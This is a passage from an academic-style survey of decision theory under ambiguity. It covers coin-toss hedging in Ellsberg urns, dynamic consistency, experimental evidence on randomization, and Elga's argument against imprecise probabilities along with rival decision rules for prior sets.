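A known bet tempts the agent in the same way as another toss. Bade (2022), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, adds a known lottery, with a slightly less than even chance of winning, to the unknown urn. Suppose the lottery is worth 0.45. Before the toss, the agent prefers the coin, which is worth 0.50. After the toss, it holds a bet worth 0.25 and prefers the lottery. If the agent foresees this change and plans around it, it knows it will end up with the lottery however the coin lands, so it may as well take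 the lottery at once. The coin is better than the lottery in both states, just as it was better than the bet on white, but the agent cannot rely on itself to follow the coin's result.

An agent that expects only part of the hedge has the same problem. In the earlier example for Ke and Zhang's model, each act was worth 0.2 and the coin 0.4. If a sure payoff of 0.3 is also available, the agent prefers the coin to the sure payoff, but then prefers the sure payoff to whichever act the coin selects. Akita and Nakamura count this possible reversal against models in which agents like early lotteries. They note that an agent who dislikes such lotteries never tosses a coin between two inferior acts when a better one is available.

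But such an agent is open to the opposite reversal. In their two-state example, the coin is worth 1/4 and each bet 1/2. Suppose the agent can exchange its bet for a sure 0.3 after the toss. Before the toss, it prefers planning to take the 0.3 to planning to keep whichever bet comes up. After the toss, it can choose the prior set that suits the bet it holds, so it values the bet at 1/2 and keeps it. An agent that evaluates each bet afresh therefore changes its mind whether it likes or dislikes the early coin.

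### What dynamic consistency rules out

This leaves indifference as the only stable attitude for an agent that evaluates afresh. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2016), in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, prove that dynamic consistency makes an agent indifferent to lotteries drawn before the state, and that a dynamically consistent, ambiguity-averse agent can still strictly prefer some lotteries drawn after it. For the urn, the first half follows in a few steps:

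1. Before the toss, the agent is indifferent between red and black.
2. After heads, it is still indifferent between them, since the coin reveals nothing about the urn.
3. Compare the plan "red after heads, black after tails" with the plan "black after heads, black after tails". The two are identical after tails and equally good after heads, so a dynamically consistent agent is indifferent between them before the toss.
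4. The second plan is simply a bet on black, so the coin is worth the same as a bet on black.

If the agent prefers red, similar steps show that the coin is worth no more than red. These steps don't rely on the maxmin rule, so they also apply to other theories of ambiguity.

Besides dynamic consistency, step 2 assumes that the agent ranks the remaining acts after the toss exactly as it ranked them before, whatever plan it was following. Bade calls this condition strong independence and proves that an ambiguity-averse agent who satisfies both conditions must be an expected-utility maximiser. Eichberger and colleagues reach a weaker conclusion, in which the agent can remain averse to ambiguity, because they do not share Bade's further assumption that the early coin is worth as much as the late one. For the urn, the late coin is worth 1/2, and step 4 makes the early coin equal in value to a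 bet on black. Under Bade's assumption, a bet on black must therefore also be worth 1/2, which leaves the agent with no ambiguity aversion. Without it, a bet on black can stay at 1/4, and the early coin drops to 1/4 as well.

An ambiguity-averse agent must therefore give up the equal value of early and late coins, dynamic consistency, or the rule that the toss leaves the ranking of the bets unchanged. The agent who keeps tossing forever gives up dynamic consistency. Bade recommends giving up dynamic consistency only for coin results and keeping it for news about the world, because an agent who is inconsistent about news may prefer to stay ignorant.

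Prior sets show what happens if the agent gives up the equal value instead. A maxmin agent that updates each of its priors in the usual way is dynamically consistent if its prior set is rectangular, meaning that the set contains every combination of its own marginal and conditional probabilities for the given order of news. If the coin comes first, the marginal chance of heads is 1/2 and the conditional chances of red, one after heads and one after tails, each run from 1/4 to 3/4. The set of all these combinations, including a 1/4 chance of red after heads with a 3/4 chance after tails, is the second of the two prior sets above. With this set, the agent values the coin at 1/4 both before and after the toss. It becomes consistent by admitting priors on which the coin and the colour are related, though it has no evidence that they are.

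If the agent learns the colour first, the independent prior set is already rectangular. The chance of red ranges from 1/4 to 3/4, and the coin is fair whichever colour comes up, so there are no further combinations to add. The agent can value the late coin at 1/2 both before and after seeing the ball. A strict preference for late coins is therefore compatible with dynamic consistency.

### The mother's treat

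The remaining option is to let the toss change how the agent ranks the bets. Mark Machina defended this option in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), with an example about known odds. A mother has two children and one treat that she cannot divide. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either. After the toss, the losing child objects that their mother preferred a toss to giving the winner the treat, so she ought to toss again if her preferences have not changed.

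The mother can reasonably answer that the loser has already had a fair chance. If she tossed again only because this child lost the first toss, the first winner's overall chance would be 1/4 and the other child's would be 3/4. She wanted even chances, and handing over the treat keeps them even. Machina argues more generally that a risk someone has borne can still matter after it is over. An agent whose preferences violate the independence axiom cares about the whole distribution of results, including results that can no longer happen. To apply its original preferences consistently, it must keep counting the branch that the coin ruled out.

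The same method can be applied to the urn. Let the coin land heads, and keep the independent prior set. The agent had planned to bet on black after tails, and it now evaluates each option together with that bet. If it switches to black after heads, for example, it is betting on black on both sides of the coin, which wins with a probability as low as 0.25. The table compares this method with a fresh application of the maxmin rule, and includes the known lottery worth 0.45:

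| Option after heads | Counting only what can still happen | Counting the tails branch too |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red, as planned | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Bet on black instead | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Toss again and obey | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Take the known lottery | 0.45 | 0.35 |

An agent that takes the tails branch into account needs no willpower to carry out its plan, because it now prefers the planned bet to its other options. It values the early coin at 1/2 and never tosses twice, and the coin and the urn are independent under its priors.

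The opposing view, which decision theorists call consequentialism, is that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Two agents with the same prior set might each hold a bet on red, one received as a gift and the other obtained by tossing the coin. They face the same urn with the same evidence, and each can exchange the bet for the known lottery. The first agent exchanges it. The second refuses only because it would have held a bet on black if the coin had landed tails, even though that bet can no longer pay anything.

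The mother is a weaker counterexample to this view than she first appears. A consequentialist can say that the toss changes her outcomes, since giving the treat to a child who won it fairly is not the same as giving it to a favourite. If the description of the outcome includes the fairness of the procedure, she can consider only what lies ahead and still refuse to toss again. The bettor's outcomes do not change in this way, because it will receive 1 or nothing and nobody is owed a chance. So the example shows that a past risk can matter to a reasonable person, but gives little reason to think it should matter to someone who only wants to win the bet.

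A defender of Machina can answer that an ambiguity-averse agent dislikes dependence on the urn's composition, and that this dependence is a property of the whole plan. If most of the balls are black, the agent will probably lose after heads, but the same composition would have favoured it after tails. Ellsberg's willingness to pay full price for a colour that a coin had selected fits this view. But it is hard to say which past chances belong to the plan. The agent that received its bet as a gift might recall some accident that could as easily have brought it a bet on black, and count that too. Machina's approach gives a clear answer only when the agent made a plan before the toss and can remember it.

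If an agent carries out its best plans, its behaviour does not reveal ambiguity aversion, because Kuzmics shows that its choices fit some single prior. Bade proves that they still do when the agent also receives news.

People who dislike ambiguity seem to lean towards consequentialism. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues had subjects choose before and after a signal about a ball drawn from a three-colour urn. Most ambiguity-neutral subjects satisfied both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, and most ambiguity-averse subjects satisfied consequentialism. Unlike a coin toss, the signal carried information about the ball, and the result describes what people do rather than which principle is right. Still, it suggests that many ambiguity-averse people would reconsider after a toss.

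### A device that binds

An agent that cannot trust itself to follow the coin toss can delegate the bet. Suppose it gives a clerk signed instructions to toss the coin and bet accordingly. The agent makes its only decision before the toss, when the coin is worth 0.50, so its later preferences cannot change the bet. It can therefore choose the coin over the known lottery, which is worth 0.45, and it cannot toss again.

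The value of the clerk's service depends on what the agent would do without it. If the only options after the toss are red and black, and these are exactly equal in value, the agent can obey the coin unaided and should pay nothing. A slight imbalance changes this. Suppose the chance of red runs from 0.26 to 0.75, so that red is worth 0.26 and black 0.25. An agent that decides afresh after the toss now bets on red whether the coin lands heads or tails. Its plan is worth 0.26, while the coin toss enforced by the clerk is still worth 0.50. The agent would therefore pay up to 0.24 to have the clerk enforce the coin's choice, even though after tails it would gain only 0.01 by switching to red.

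Secrecy can have the same effect as force. If the clerk places the bet and hides the coin's result until someone has shown the ball, the agent holds a ticket worth 0.50 and never a bare bet on red or black, just as if the coin were tossed after the draw. Suppose that the agent may swap the ticket for the known lottery at any time, and that it knows how it would react to the result. It will then pay up to 0.05 not to be told the result, even though the coin carries no information about the urn.

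Neither arrangement helps an agent that doubts the urn rather than its own willingness to follow the coin. If it thinks someone might choose the ball after seeing the coin, it values the signed slip at 1/4, the same as a single bet. It needs Raiffa's precaution of drawing the ball and locking it away before the toss. To test whether people value the hedge itself, an experimenter has to provide both the locked ball and the binding coin. Otherwise, a subject who turns down the coin may be worried that the ball could be chosen after the toss or that the coin's result won't be followed.

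## Experiments that offer people the coin

In several experiments, economists have offered people a coin toss that would settle their choice for them, sometimes after the ball had been drawn. An ambiguity-averse person who evaluates lotteries state by state should welcome the offer. Most subjects in the early experiments declined it, and later work suggests that many of those who do randomise are not hedging.

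### The chameleon ticket

In *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization*, a 2009 working paper that appeared in a journal in 2011, Dominiak and Schnedler measured how much 90 people at the University of Mannheim valued different tickets. One urn held ten white and ten yellow balls, and another held 20 balls in unknown proportions. A plain ticket named an urn and a colour, and paid 100 units of experimental money if that colour came up. The "chameleon ticket" was a bet on the unknown urn, with a coin toss determining the colour, yellow for heads and white for tails. Subjects made twenty choices between each ticket and a sure payment that rose from 2.5 to 97.5 units. The point at which they switched to the payment gave the ticket's value.

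Two people gave inconsistent answers. The table sorts the other 88 by their attitude to ambiguity and by whether they valued the chameleon ticket above both plain tickets on the unknown urn, below both, or neither.

| Value of chameleon ticket | Ambiguity averse | Ambiguity neutral | Ambiguity seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above both plain tickets | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither above nor below both | 24 | 23 | 6 |
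| Below both plain tickets | 14 | 5 | 2 |

Under state-by-state evaluation, ambiguity-averse subjects with no favourite colour would be in the top row. Only 6 of the 35 such subjects were there, and 12 were in the bottom row. Among all 53 subjects with no favourite colour, the two attitudes were not reliably associated (p = 0.118, so chance alone would produce an association at least this strong about 12 per cent of the time).

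The coin toss was an early lottery, because it fixed the colour of the ticket before the draw. Result-by-result evaluation therefore predicts indifference to the coin, and dynamic consistency requires it. Dislike of the coin is harder to explain. Akita and Nakamura's model predicts a dislike of early lotteries, but they exempt the two-colour urn. Dominiak and Schnedler suggest that some people wanted to know the colour of their bet, disliked giving up control, or valued any complicated option less.

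The results for another of their tickets lend some support to the complexity explanation. This ticket gave the holder a bet on heads if the ball was yellow, and the sure amount the holder had said that bet was worth if the ball was white. Anyone who thinks the coin and the urn are independent should value the ticket the same as a plain bet on heads, but 37 per cent of subjects valued it less. These subjects also tended to dislike the chameleon ticket, though the association is weak (p = 0.056).

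### Coins tossed after the draw

In *Hedging and Ambiguity* (2016, journal version 2019), Oechssler, Rau and Roomets varied the order of events to test whether a coin is more popular when tossed late. Each of their 178 subjects at the University of Heidelberg placed two bets on the colour of a single marble drawn from a bag of 24 blue and yellow marbles. One bet applied if a coin landed heads, the other if it landed tails. A win paid €5. Betting on a different colour for each side of the coin gave an even chance of winning whatever the mix of colours in the bag.

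In one group of 60, the draw came before the coin toss. In a group of 58, the toss came between the bet and the draw. In another group of 60, a participant tossed the coin under a cup before anyone bet, and revealed it after the bets but before the draw. About a third of the first group hedged, significantly fewer than the half that random answers would produce. The order made no significant difference (p = 0.80 for the first group against the second). But with groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of timing.

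The answer sheet also listed blue first in both questions, so a person who ticked the first box each time did not hedge. When one of the lists was reversed for 57 new subjects, 44 per cent hedged, compared with 33 per cent before, but again the difference was not significant (p = 0.22). Since every bet had the same prize, a person who thought the colours equally likely and did not mind ambiguity had no reason to prefer hedging or not hedging.

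Oechssler and Roomets (2020), in *Savage vs. Anscombe-Aumann*, used unequal prizes to break such ties. They gave 124 students at the University of Arizona a single choice among six bets: blue, yellow, heads, tails, and the two ways of letting the coin pick the colour. A volunteer drew the marble and showed it before the toss. Oechssler and Roomets ran two versions, with these results:

| Kind of bet | Prize, version A | Chosen by (of 93) | Prize, version B | Chosen by (of 31) |
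|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or yellow | $21 | 24 | $22 | 15 |
| Heads or tails | $20 | 34 | $20 | 9 |
| Colour picked by the coin | $22 | 35 | $21 | 7 |

Betting on heads wins half the time. Using the coin to pick a colour to bet on also wins half the time, but pays more. If the states describe only the marble, bets on heads or tails are therefore dominated, yet 43 of the 124 subjects (35 per cent) chose one.

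Oechssler and Roomets calculate that for mistakes to produce so many dominated choices, five subjects in six must have slipped, assuming that people who slip land on each of the other five bets equally often. They find this implausible. But the three kinds of bet were chosen 39, 43 and 42 times, almost exactly what blind guessing would produce, so the case against error depends on the questionnaire that followed. Subjects who gave ambiguity-averse answers about a hypothetical three-colour urn were about 19 percentage points more likely to choose heads or tails, other answers being equal, but no more likely to let the coin pick the colour. Many people who wanted known odds seem not to have seen that the hedge supplied them.

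Savage's framework can accommodate these choices if the coin is part of the state and the chance of blue depends on how it lands. But the subjects knew that the marble would be visible before anyone tossed the coin, so they had no good reason to think the two were connected. Fewer than 5 per cent of them discussed combinations of marble and coin when they explained their choice.

### Explaining the hedge

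If people pass up the coin because they do not understand it, explaining it should change their choices. Kuzmics and colleagues tested this at the University of California, Santa Barbara, using the urns described earlier. One held 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other held 100 green or yellow balls. Each subject made one choice, which paid $10 if it won. Some could bet only on white, green or yellow, while others could also choose the coin. A fellow subject drew the balls, showed them to everyone and then tossed the coin. The experimenters placed the bet it selected, which was binding.

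Some subjects watched short videos before choosing. The "colour video" explained that the coin wins half the time whether the ball is green or yellow. The "toss video" explained that the chance of winning is unknown whether the coin lands heads or tails. In effect, the first presented state-by-state evaluation and the second result-by-result evaluation. Both were accurate, and neither recommended a bet. For subjects without the coin option, the videos described a coin they could toss in their heads.

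| Coin offered | Videos | Subjects | White | Green or yellow | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 58 | 45% | 55% | – |
| No | Colour | 44 | 27% | 73% | – |
| No | Both | 60 | 58% | 42% | – |
| Yes | None | 54 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Yes | Colour | 48 | 29% | 4% | 67% |
| Yes | Toss | 44 | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| Yes | Both | 56 | 23% | 21% | 55% |

When the coin was on offer, watching both videos changed the pattern of choices (p = 0.007). The share of people choosing the coin rose from 26 to 55 per cent. The share betting on white fell from 37 to 23 per cent, though the evidence for that fall alone is weaker (p = 0.057). Without the coin, bets on white rose from 45 to 58 per cent after both videos, but this change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.142).

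The contrast is largest among people who watched both videos, of whom 58 per cent bet on white without the coin and 23 per cent with it (p < 0.001). Without videos, the difference between 45 and 37 per cent is not significant (p = 0.402). Kuzmics and colleagues warn that they thought of testing this contrast only after seeing the data. The experiment's registration, *Choices in ambiguous settings* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2018), did list behaviour with a real and with an imaginary coin as a secondary outcome, but the contrast still needs a replication in which the test is planned in advance.

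If the result holds up, it is good evidence that some people bet on white only when no binding coin is available, as a maxmin agent would. Kuzmics and colleagues estimate that at most 35 per cent of their subjects do this (58 minus 23), assuming that everyone who bet on white with the coin available would also have done so without it.

The remaining 23 per cent bet on white even though the coin came late, was binding and had been explained to them. The models of timing discussed earlier rule this out, because the late coin is worth one half in all of them. Some of these people may still have misunderstood the bets. Confusion was more common among subjects without the coin, 17 per cent of whom said that the videos had made their preferences less clear, compared with 3 per cent of those with it.

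### When the payment rule supplies the coin

Kuzmics and colleagues asked each subject only one paid question because asking several can accidentally give subjects a way to hedge. Experimenters often ask each person several questions and pay for one picked at random. This doesn't affect an expected-utility maximiser, whose best answer to each question is the same whether or not the others are asked. But an ambiguity-averse subject may do better by choosing all the answers together so that they hedge one another.

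In *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) used two bags of two chips each. The known bag held one red chip and one blue, and the unknown bag could hold any combination of the two colours. One question offered a choice between €10 if a red chip came from the known bag and €10.20 if a red chip came from the unknown bag. The other question was the same for blue. A die then decided which answer counted, serving the same purpose as Raiffa's coin. Choosing the unknown bag twice gave an even chance of €10.20 whatever the bag contained, compared with an even chance of €10 for choosing the known bag twice. An ambiguity-averse subject who sees this will choose the unknown bag twice, as would an ambiguity-neutral subject who thinks red and blue are equally likely.

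People can still hedge when every answer is paid. If a person holds one bet on each colour and both depend on the same draw, exactly one of them wins. Dominiak and Schnedler paid for every answer but made a separate draw for each ticket. Even so, a white and a yellow ticket on the unknown urn together bring one win on average, whatever the urn contains. They tried to limit this hedging by not telling participants which tickets would follow.

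To measure the effect, Baillon and colleagues had 84 subjects choose a colour and then answer only the question about that colour. Half of them chose the known bag. Among subjects who answered both questions, 28.7 per cent chose the known bag twice when the die was rolled before the choices and the result hidden, and 25.3 per cent did so when it was rolled after the draw. Both figures are well below 50 per cent (p < 0.01), but they do not differ reliably (p = 0.73). Two other groups, who answered six questions, gave similar results. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated their answers as one plan and that the order of the die roll and the draw did not matter to them.

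Choosing the unknown bag twice was by far the most common pair of answers. If people had picked bags at random, all four pairs would have been equally common, though people would still have chosen the known bag half the time when asked once and twice in a row a quarter of the time.

In a follow-up with 215 subjects, Baillon and colleagues sometimes filled the unknown bag only after the random selection. In the models of Saito and of Ke and Zhang, the worst-case contents can then depend on the result, so the hedge fails. Ambiguity aversion was still 11 percentage points lower with random payment than with a single question, but this is weak evidence (p = 0.093), partly because the pandemic cut the study short. When people answered a single question, filling the bag afterwards rather than before made no detectable difference, so there was no sign that they had been randomising in their heads.

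These subjects apparently hedged more readily than those who had to ask for a coin, perhaps because they only had to choose the better-paid bag twice and never had to pick an option with a coin in it. People also seem to hedge when they can divide their money. In *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), subjects bought securities that paid off in different states, and they showed ambiguity aversion mainly by evening out their holdings across the states with unknown probabilities. Equal holdings give the same protection as a fair coin, without a toss whose result might tempt the owner to reconsider.

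### Other reasons to randomise

A person may also choose a coin flip because two options seem equally good, or because the person cannot rank them, in which case decision theorists call the person's preferences incomplete. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports an experiment designed to separate these motives from hedging. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students at the University of Toronto looked at two shapes and could win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on the larger one. They could bet on either shape or set the odds of a lottery between the two bets.

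Participants also compared each bet with lotteries that had known chances of winning, and reported the chance at which they would switch from the bet to the lottery. If they were unsure, they could report a range, and a fair coin decided between the bet and any lottery whose chance fell within it. A maxmin agent never benefits from reporting a range, because a known lottery has the same chance of winning in every state and so can't hedge the bet.

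A wider class of models allows ranges but still limits them. Suppose that someone reports 0.45 to 0.55 for both shapes. At a known chance of 0.55, this person would rather toss a coin between the left bet and the lottery than take the lottery, and the same goes for the right bet. Anyone who likes mixtures must then also accept an even mixture of these two coin tosses. One of the two bets is sure to win, so the combined chance of winning is

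¼·(left wins) + ¼·(right wins) + ½·0.55 = 0.25 + 0.275 = 0.525.

This person would be accepting a known chance of 0.525 instead of 0.55, which nobody who wants the prize should do. A complete ranking that favours mixtures cannot explain the reported ranges.

Subjects randomised between the two shapes in 63 per cent of rounds. Halevy and colleagues attribute 32 per cent of these cases to indifference, since the subjects valued each bet at exactly one half. Another 38 per cent fit a preference for mixtures, the motive behind hedging. The remaining 30 per cent fit neither explanation, and Halevy and colleagues count them as incomplete preferences. They regard this figure as a lower bound, because someone who cannot rank the bets may give answers that look like hedging.

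The results count against maxmin expected utility as a description of people. Its distinctive pattern, two exact values that add up to less than 1, appeared in only 0.5 per cent of all rounds. When subjects reported a range, their answers contradicted the common models with several priors 90 per cent of the time. But the subjects were judging areas by eye, which differs from betting on an urn, and each was paid for one randomly selected question. The classification assumes that subjects answered every question in isolation, but about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects in *Randomize at Your Own Risk* seem not to have done so. Halevy and colleagues report that their results hold when they allow for this.

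Work from 2026 also suggests that much randomising is not hedging. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, studied choices between lotteries with known odds, where there is no ambiguity to hedge, and found that less than 15 per cent of observations fit a preference for mixtures. *Randomization preference and the reversal of order axiom* (2026) reports a strong preference for randomising, in contrast to the low demand for the coin in Mannheim and Heidelberg. But its subjects often violated stochastic dominance, choosing one option when another gave better odds of the good prizes. The results fit none of the theories considered, including those of Saito and of Ke and Zhang. A maxmin agent would not accept worse odds in order to randomise.

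### From choices to reasons

These experiments bear on rationality only if what people choose is linked to what they have reason to choose. Kuzmics and colleagues take this link from Ellsberg's thesis that a choice has normative appeal for a person who still makes it after thorough reflection. By this standard, a first reaction to an unfamiliar urn is weak evidence, and people can correct themselves. They cite a 2022 experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck on choices with known odds, in which subjects learned that their choices conflicted with a principle they had endorsed. The subjects changed the choice in 47 per cent of cases and gave up the principle in 13 per cent.

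With the urns, though, the result of reflection depends on what people are given to reflect on. Among subjects without the coin, 27 per cent bet on white after the colour video alone and 58 per cent after both videos. The toss video contains no error, since a bet on green is ambiguous once the coin has landed heads. Raiffa disagrees with Ellsberg's defenders about whether this ambiguity is a reason against the coin, and counting the people each video persuades cannot settle that disagreement.

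The data are more useful against the argument's factual claims. Ambiguity-averse people need not see a coin as a hedge, and most of the evidence conflicts with uncertainty aversion as a description of how they think about coins. When a late, binding coin is on offer, betting on white is a mistake even by the maxmin rule.

In Mannheim, Heidelberg, Arizona and Santa Barbara, the experimenters carried out the result of the coin toss themselves. Subjects who chose the coin could not ask for another toss or switch to the known urn after it landed heads. Their choices show how much people value a binding coin toss, but not whether they would follow the result if they were free to ignore it, or whether they should.

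## Two bets refused one at a time: Elga's test of imprecise probabilities

A coin toss can combine two ambiguous bets into one bet with known odds. An agent allowed to hold both bets can get the same protection without a coin. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) argues against prior sets using a case where the agent seems to miss this chance. The paper begins with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers think this evidence supports only a range for the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 10 to 80 per cent. They call such ranges imprecise probabilities, and usually represent them by a prior set. Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent never has them, because there is no acceptable rule for acting on them.

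### Bets A and B

Let H be a proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow. A bookmaker offers the agent bet A, waits for an answer, and then offers bet B. With bet A, the agent loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. With bet B, the agent wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The last column of the table gives each plan's lowest expected payoff when the probability of H can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9.

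| Plan | H true | H false | Worst case over the prior set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Accept only A | −$10 | $15 | −$7.50 |
| Accept only B | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The agent cares only about money and values every dollar equally. It knows from the start that both offers are coming, and it learns nothing about H between them. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent in this position accepts at least one bet. Refusing both leaves the agent $5 worse off than accepting both, whether or not it rains. The agent need not accept both, since someone confident of rain does better with B alone.

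An expected-utility maximiser always meets this standard. If h is its probability for H, bet A is worth 15 − 25h and bet B is worth 25h − 10. The two values add up to 5, so at least one is positive. A maxmin agent that evaluates the bets one at a time does not meet the standard. Bet A is worth −$7.50 if h is 0.9, and bet B is worth −$7.50 if h is 0.1, so the agent refuses both.

Elga considers several rules that would prevent the double refusal. An agent could bet as though its probability were the midpoint of its range. But then evidence too thin to fix a probability would still fix an exact price for every bet, and the range would have no purpose. Or the agent could discard every prior that does not support the choice it has just made. Refusing A would leave only priors that give H a probability of at least 0.6, and B is a good bet under all of them. On this rule, though, a person who puts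 on a rain poncho has to become more confident that it will rain.

The agent could also keep its beliefs and accept B because it planned to, or because refusing both bets would be an irrational sequence. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. If Sally has refused A, accepting B has the same consequences for her as if nobody had offered her A. Elga concludes that refusing B is either rational in both situations or irrational in both. This is the consequentialist objection to Machina's mother, applied to a refused bet instead of a lost coin toss.

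### Knowing that both bets are coming

Elga had listed Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule among those that allow an agent to refuse both bets. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defended the rule, and Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded the point. An agent that knows both bets are coming can work out how it will respond to B:

- If it has accepted A, accepting B gives it a sure $5. Refusing B leaves it with A alone, which is worth −$7.50. It will accept B.
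- If it has refused A, accepting B is worth −$7.50 and refusing it is worth nothing. It will refuse B.

Accepting A therefore leads to $5 and refusing A leads to $0, so the agent accepts A and then B.

This agent needs no promise or clerk to keep it to its plan, because it still holds A when the second offer comes, and B protects it against the state in which A loses. An agent that has tossed Raiffa's coin is in a worse position, because it would have held the balancing bet only if the coin had landed the other way. A forum post, *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, compares ambiguous bets to boots. Nobody pays half the price of a pair for a single boot unless they already own the other one. Elga's two bets need no correction, but to make the agent keep its bet after a coin toss as well, the post has to add one for the bet it would otherwise have held, "the ghost of a departed bet".

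The case of Sally does not count against the maxmin agent either, because the agent refuses B both when it has refused A and when nobody offered A. It accepts B only when it holds A, and holding A changes the consequences of accepting B. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, makes this point in defence of the rule. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that a maxmin agent accepts at least one of the bets, whatever range of probabilities it gives H, so long as it can predict its own choice. It must know its own prior set, expect to be rational and to keep the same opinion about H, and be sure that it will remember its answer to the first offer.

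Mahtani doubts that such an agent can make the prediction. Most people would pay one cent for a ticket worth $1 if it rains in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day, and would refuse to pay 99 cents, but at 45 cents they would waver and decide on a whim. Mahtani takes this instability to be the mark of an imprecise probability. For an agent who has refused A, accepting B is like paying 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if H is true, and at that price the agent wavers. People who cannot predict their answer to B cannot use it to decide about A.

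This is a good objection to the maxmin rule as a description of people who waver. It is less damaging to the rule as advice, because an agent that follows the rule does not waver. Even an agent that is unsure whether it will accept B can use the argument. If its chance of accepting B after A is known to be c, accepting A has a worst-case value of 5c − 7.5(1 − c), which is positive whenever c is above 0.6, while refusing A is worth at most 0 in the worst case.

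However, the rule's predictability exposes it to Elga's complaint about midpoints. A maxmin agent with a range from 0.1 to 0.9 will pay at most $10 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true, and will sell such a ticket, which it must then honour, for no less than $90. These prices are exact, even though the evidence was supposed to be too vague to support exact prices. This will disappoint anyone who wanted imprecise probabilities to leave many choices open, but it will satisfy someone who wanted them as a reason for caution, since the caution lies in the gap between the two prices.

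### A coin between the bets

The agent could instead toss a fair coin to decide which of the two bets to accept. Whether H is true or false, the agent would then be equally likely to lose $10 or win $15, so its expected payoff would be $2.50 in each state. Under state-by-state evaluation, tossing the coin is therefore better than refusing both bets.

The coin doesn't help answer Elga, though. An agent that considers one bet at a time cannot see the benefit, because tossing a coin over whether to accept A, while ignoring B, has a worst-case expected value of −$3.75. The coin hedges only in a plan that covers both bets, and an agent with such a plan could instead accept both and be sure of $5, which is twice what the coin is worth under every prior.

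The coin matters if the bookmaker allows the agent only one bet. No single act is then better than refusal in both states, which removes the support for Elga's premise. A maxmin agent refuses both bets unless it has a binding coin, in which case it tosses the coin to choose between them. Refusal is not the best choice under any prior, so an expected-utility maximiser always takes one of the bets. Whether an agent with a set of priors may still refuse depends on its decision rule.

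### Three rules for a prior set

Maxmin expected utility, which statisticians call Gamma-maximin, has two main rivals. Both sort the available acts into permissible and impermissible ones, and often more than one act is permissible.

- E-admissibility, proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an act if it has the highest expected utility on the menu, alone or tied, under at least one prior in the set.
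- Maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley favoured, permits an act unless some single rival has a higher expected utility under every prior in the set.

Every E-admissible act is maximal, because some prior makes it best, and no rival can beat it under that prior. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues separate the three rules with a menu of three options, (1, 0), (0, 1) and a sure 0.4, where the first state has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75.

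| Act | Lowest expected utility | Maxmin | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | Rejected | Permitted | Permitted |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | Rejected | Permitted | Permitted |
| Sure 0.4 | 0.40 | Chosen | Permitted | Rejected |

Under any prior, the better of the two risky acts is worth at least 0.5, so the sure 0.4 is never best and is therefore not E-admissible. But it is maximal, because each risky act is worth only 0.25 under some prior, and so neither beats it under every prior.

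If the agent can also toss a fair coin to choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the toss has an expected payoff of 0.5 in both states. It therefore dominates the sure payoff of 0.4, which all three rules now exclude. Maxmin selects the coin toss, and maximality now permits the same acts as E-admissibility.

This agreement holds more generally. Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options when the menu consists of finitely many acts and every lottery over them, there are finitely many states, and the prior set is convex and closed (it includes its boundary). Schervish and colleagues extend the result to convex open sets, which include none of their boundary. The reasoning is that of the complete class theorem, with the adversary confined to the agent's prior set. If an act is not best under any prior in the set, some single lottery beats it under all of them. Only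 Walley's result also covers suitable menus built from infinitely many acts.

The rules can still differ if the prior set includes only part of its boundary. In a three-state example, Schervish and colleagues compare a sure 0.2 with the acts (1, 0, 0) and (−1.8, 1.2, 0.2). Their set excludes exactly the boundary priors under which the last act would tie for best, but includes the other priors on the same edge. The last act is not best under any prior in the set, but no lottery over the other two acts beats it under every prior in the set.

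### Permitting a lottery and requiring one

In the menu with the coin, maxmin makes the lottery strictly better than either of the acts it might select, whereas the other two rules only permit the lottery. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) prove in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* that a lottery is E-admissible exactly when all the acts it might select are best under the same prior in the set. Each of those acts is then E-admissible too, so the agent never has to randomise. In the example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie for best when the states are equally likely. E-admissibility therefore permits either act and a lottery between them at any odds, including 99 to 1, while maxmin requires even odds.

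Maximality does not require lotteries either. To be the only permitted option on a finite menu, a lottery would have to beat each of its component acts under every prior. It cannot, because its expected utility under each prior is an average of theirs. Under maximality, a lottery can still rule out a third act, such as the sure 0.4.

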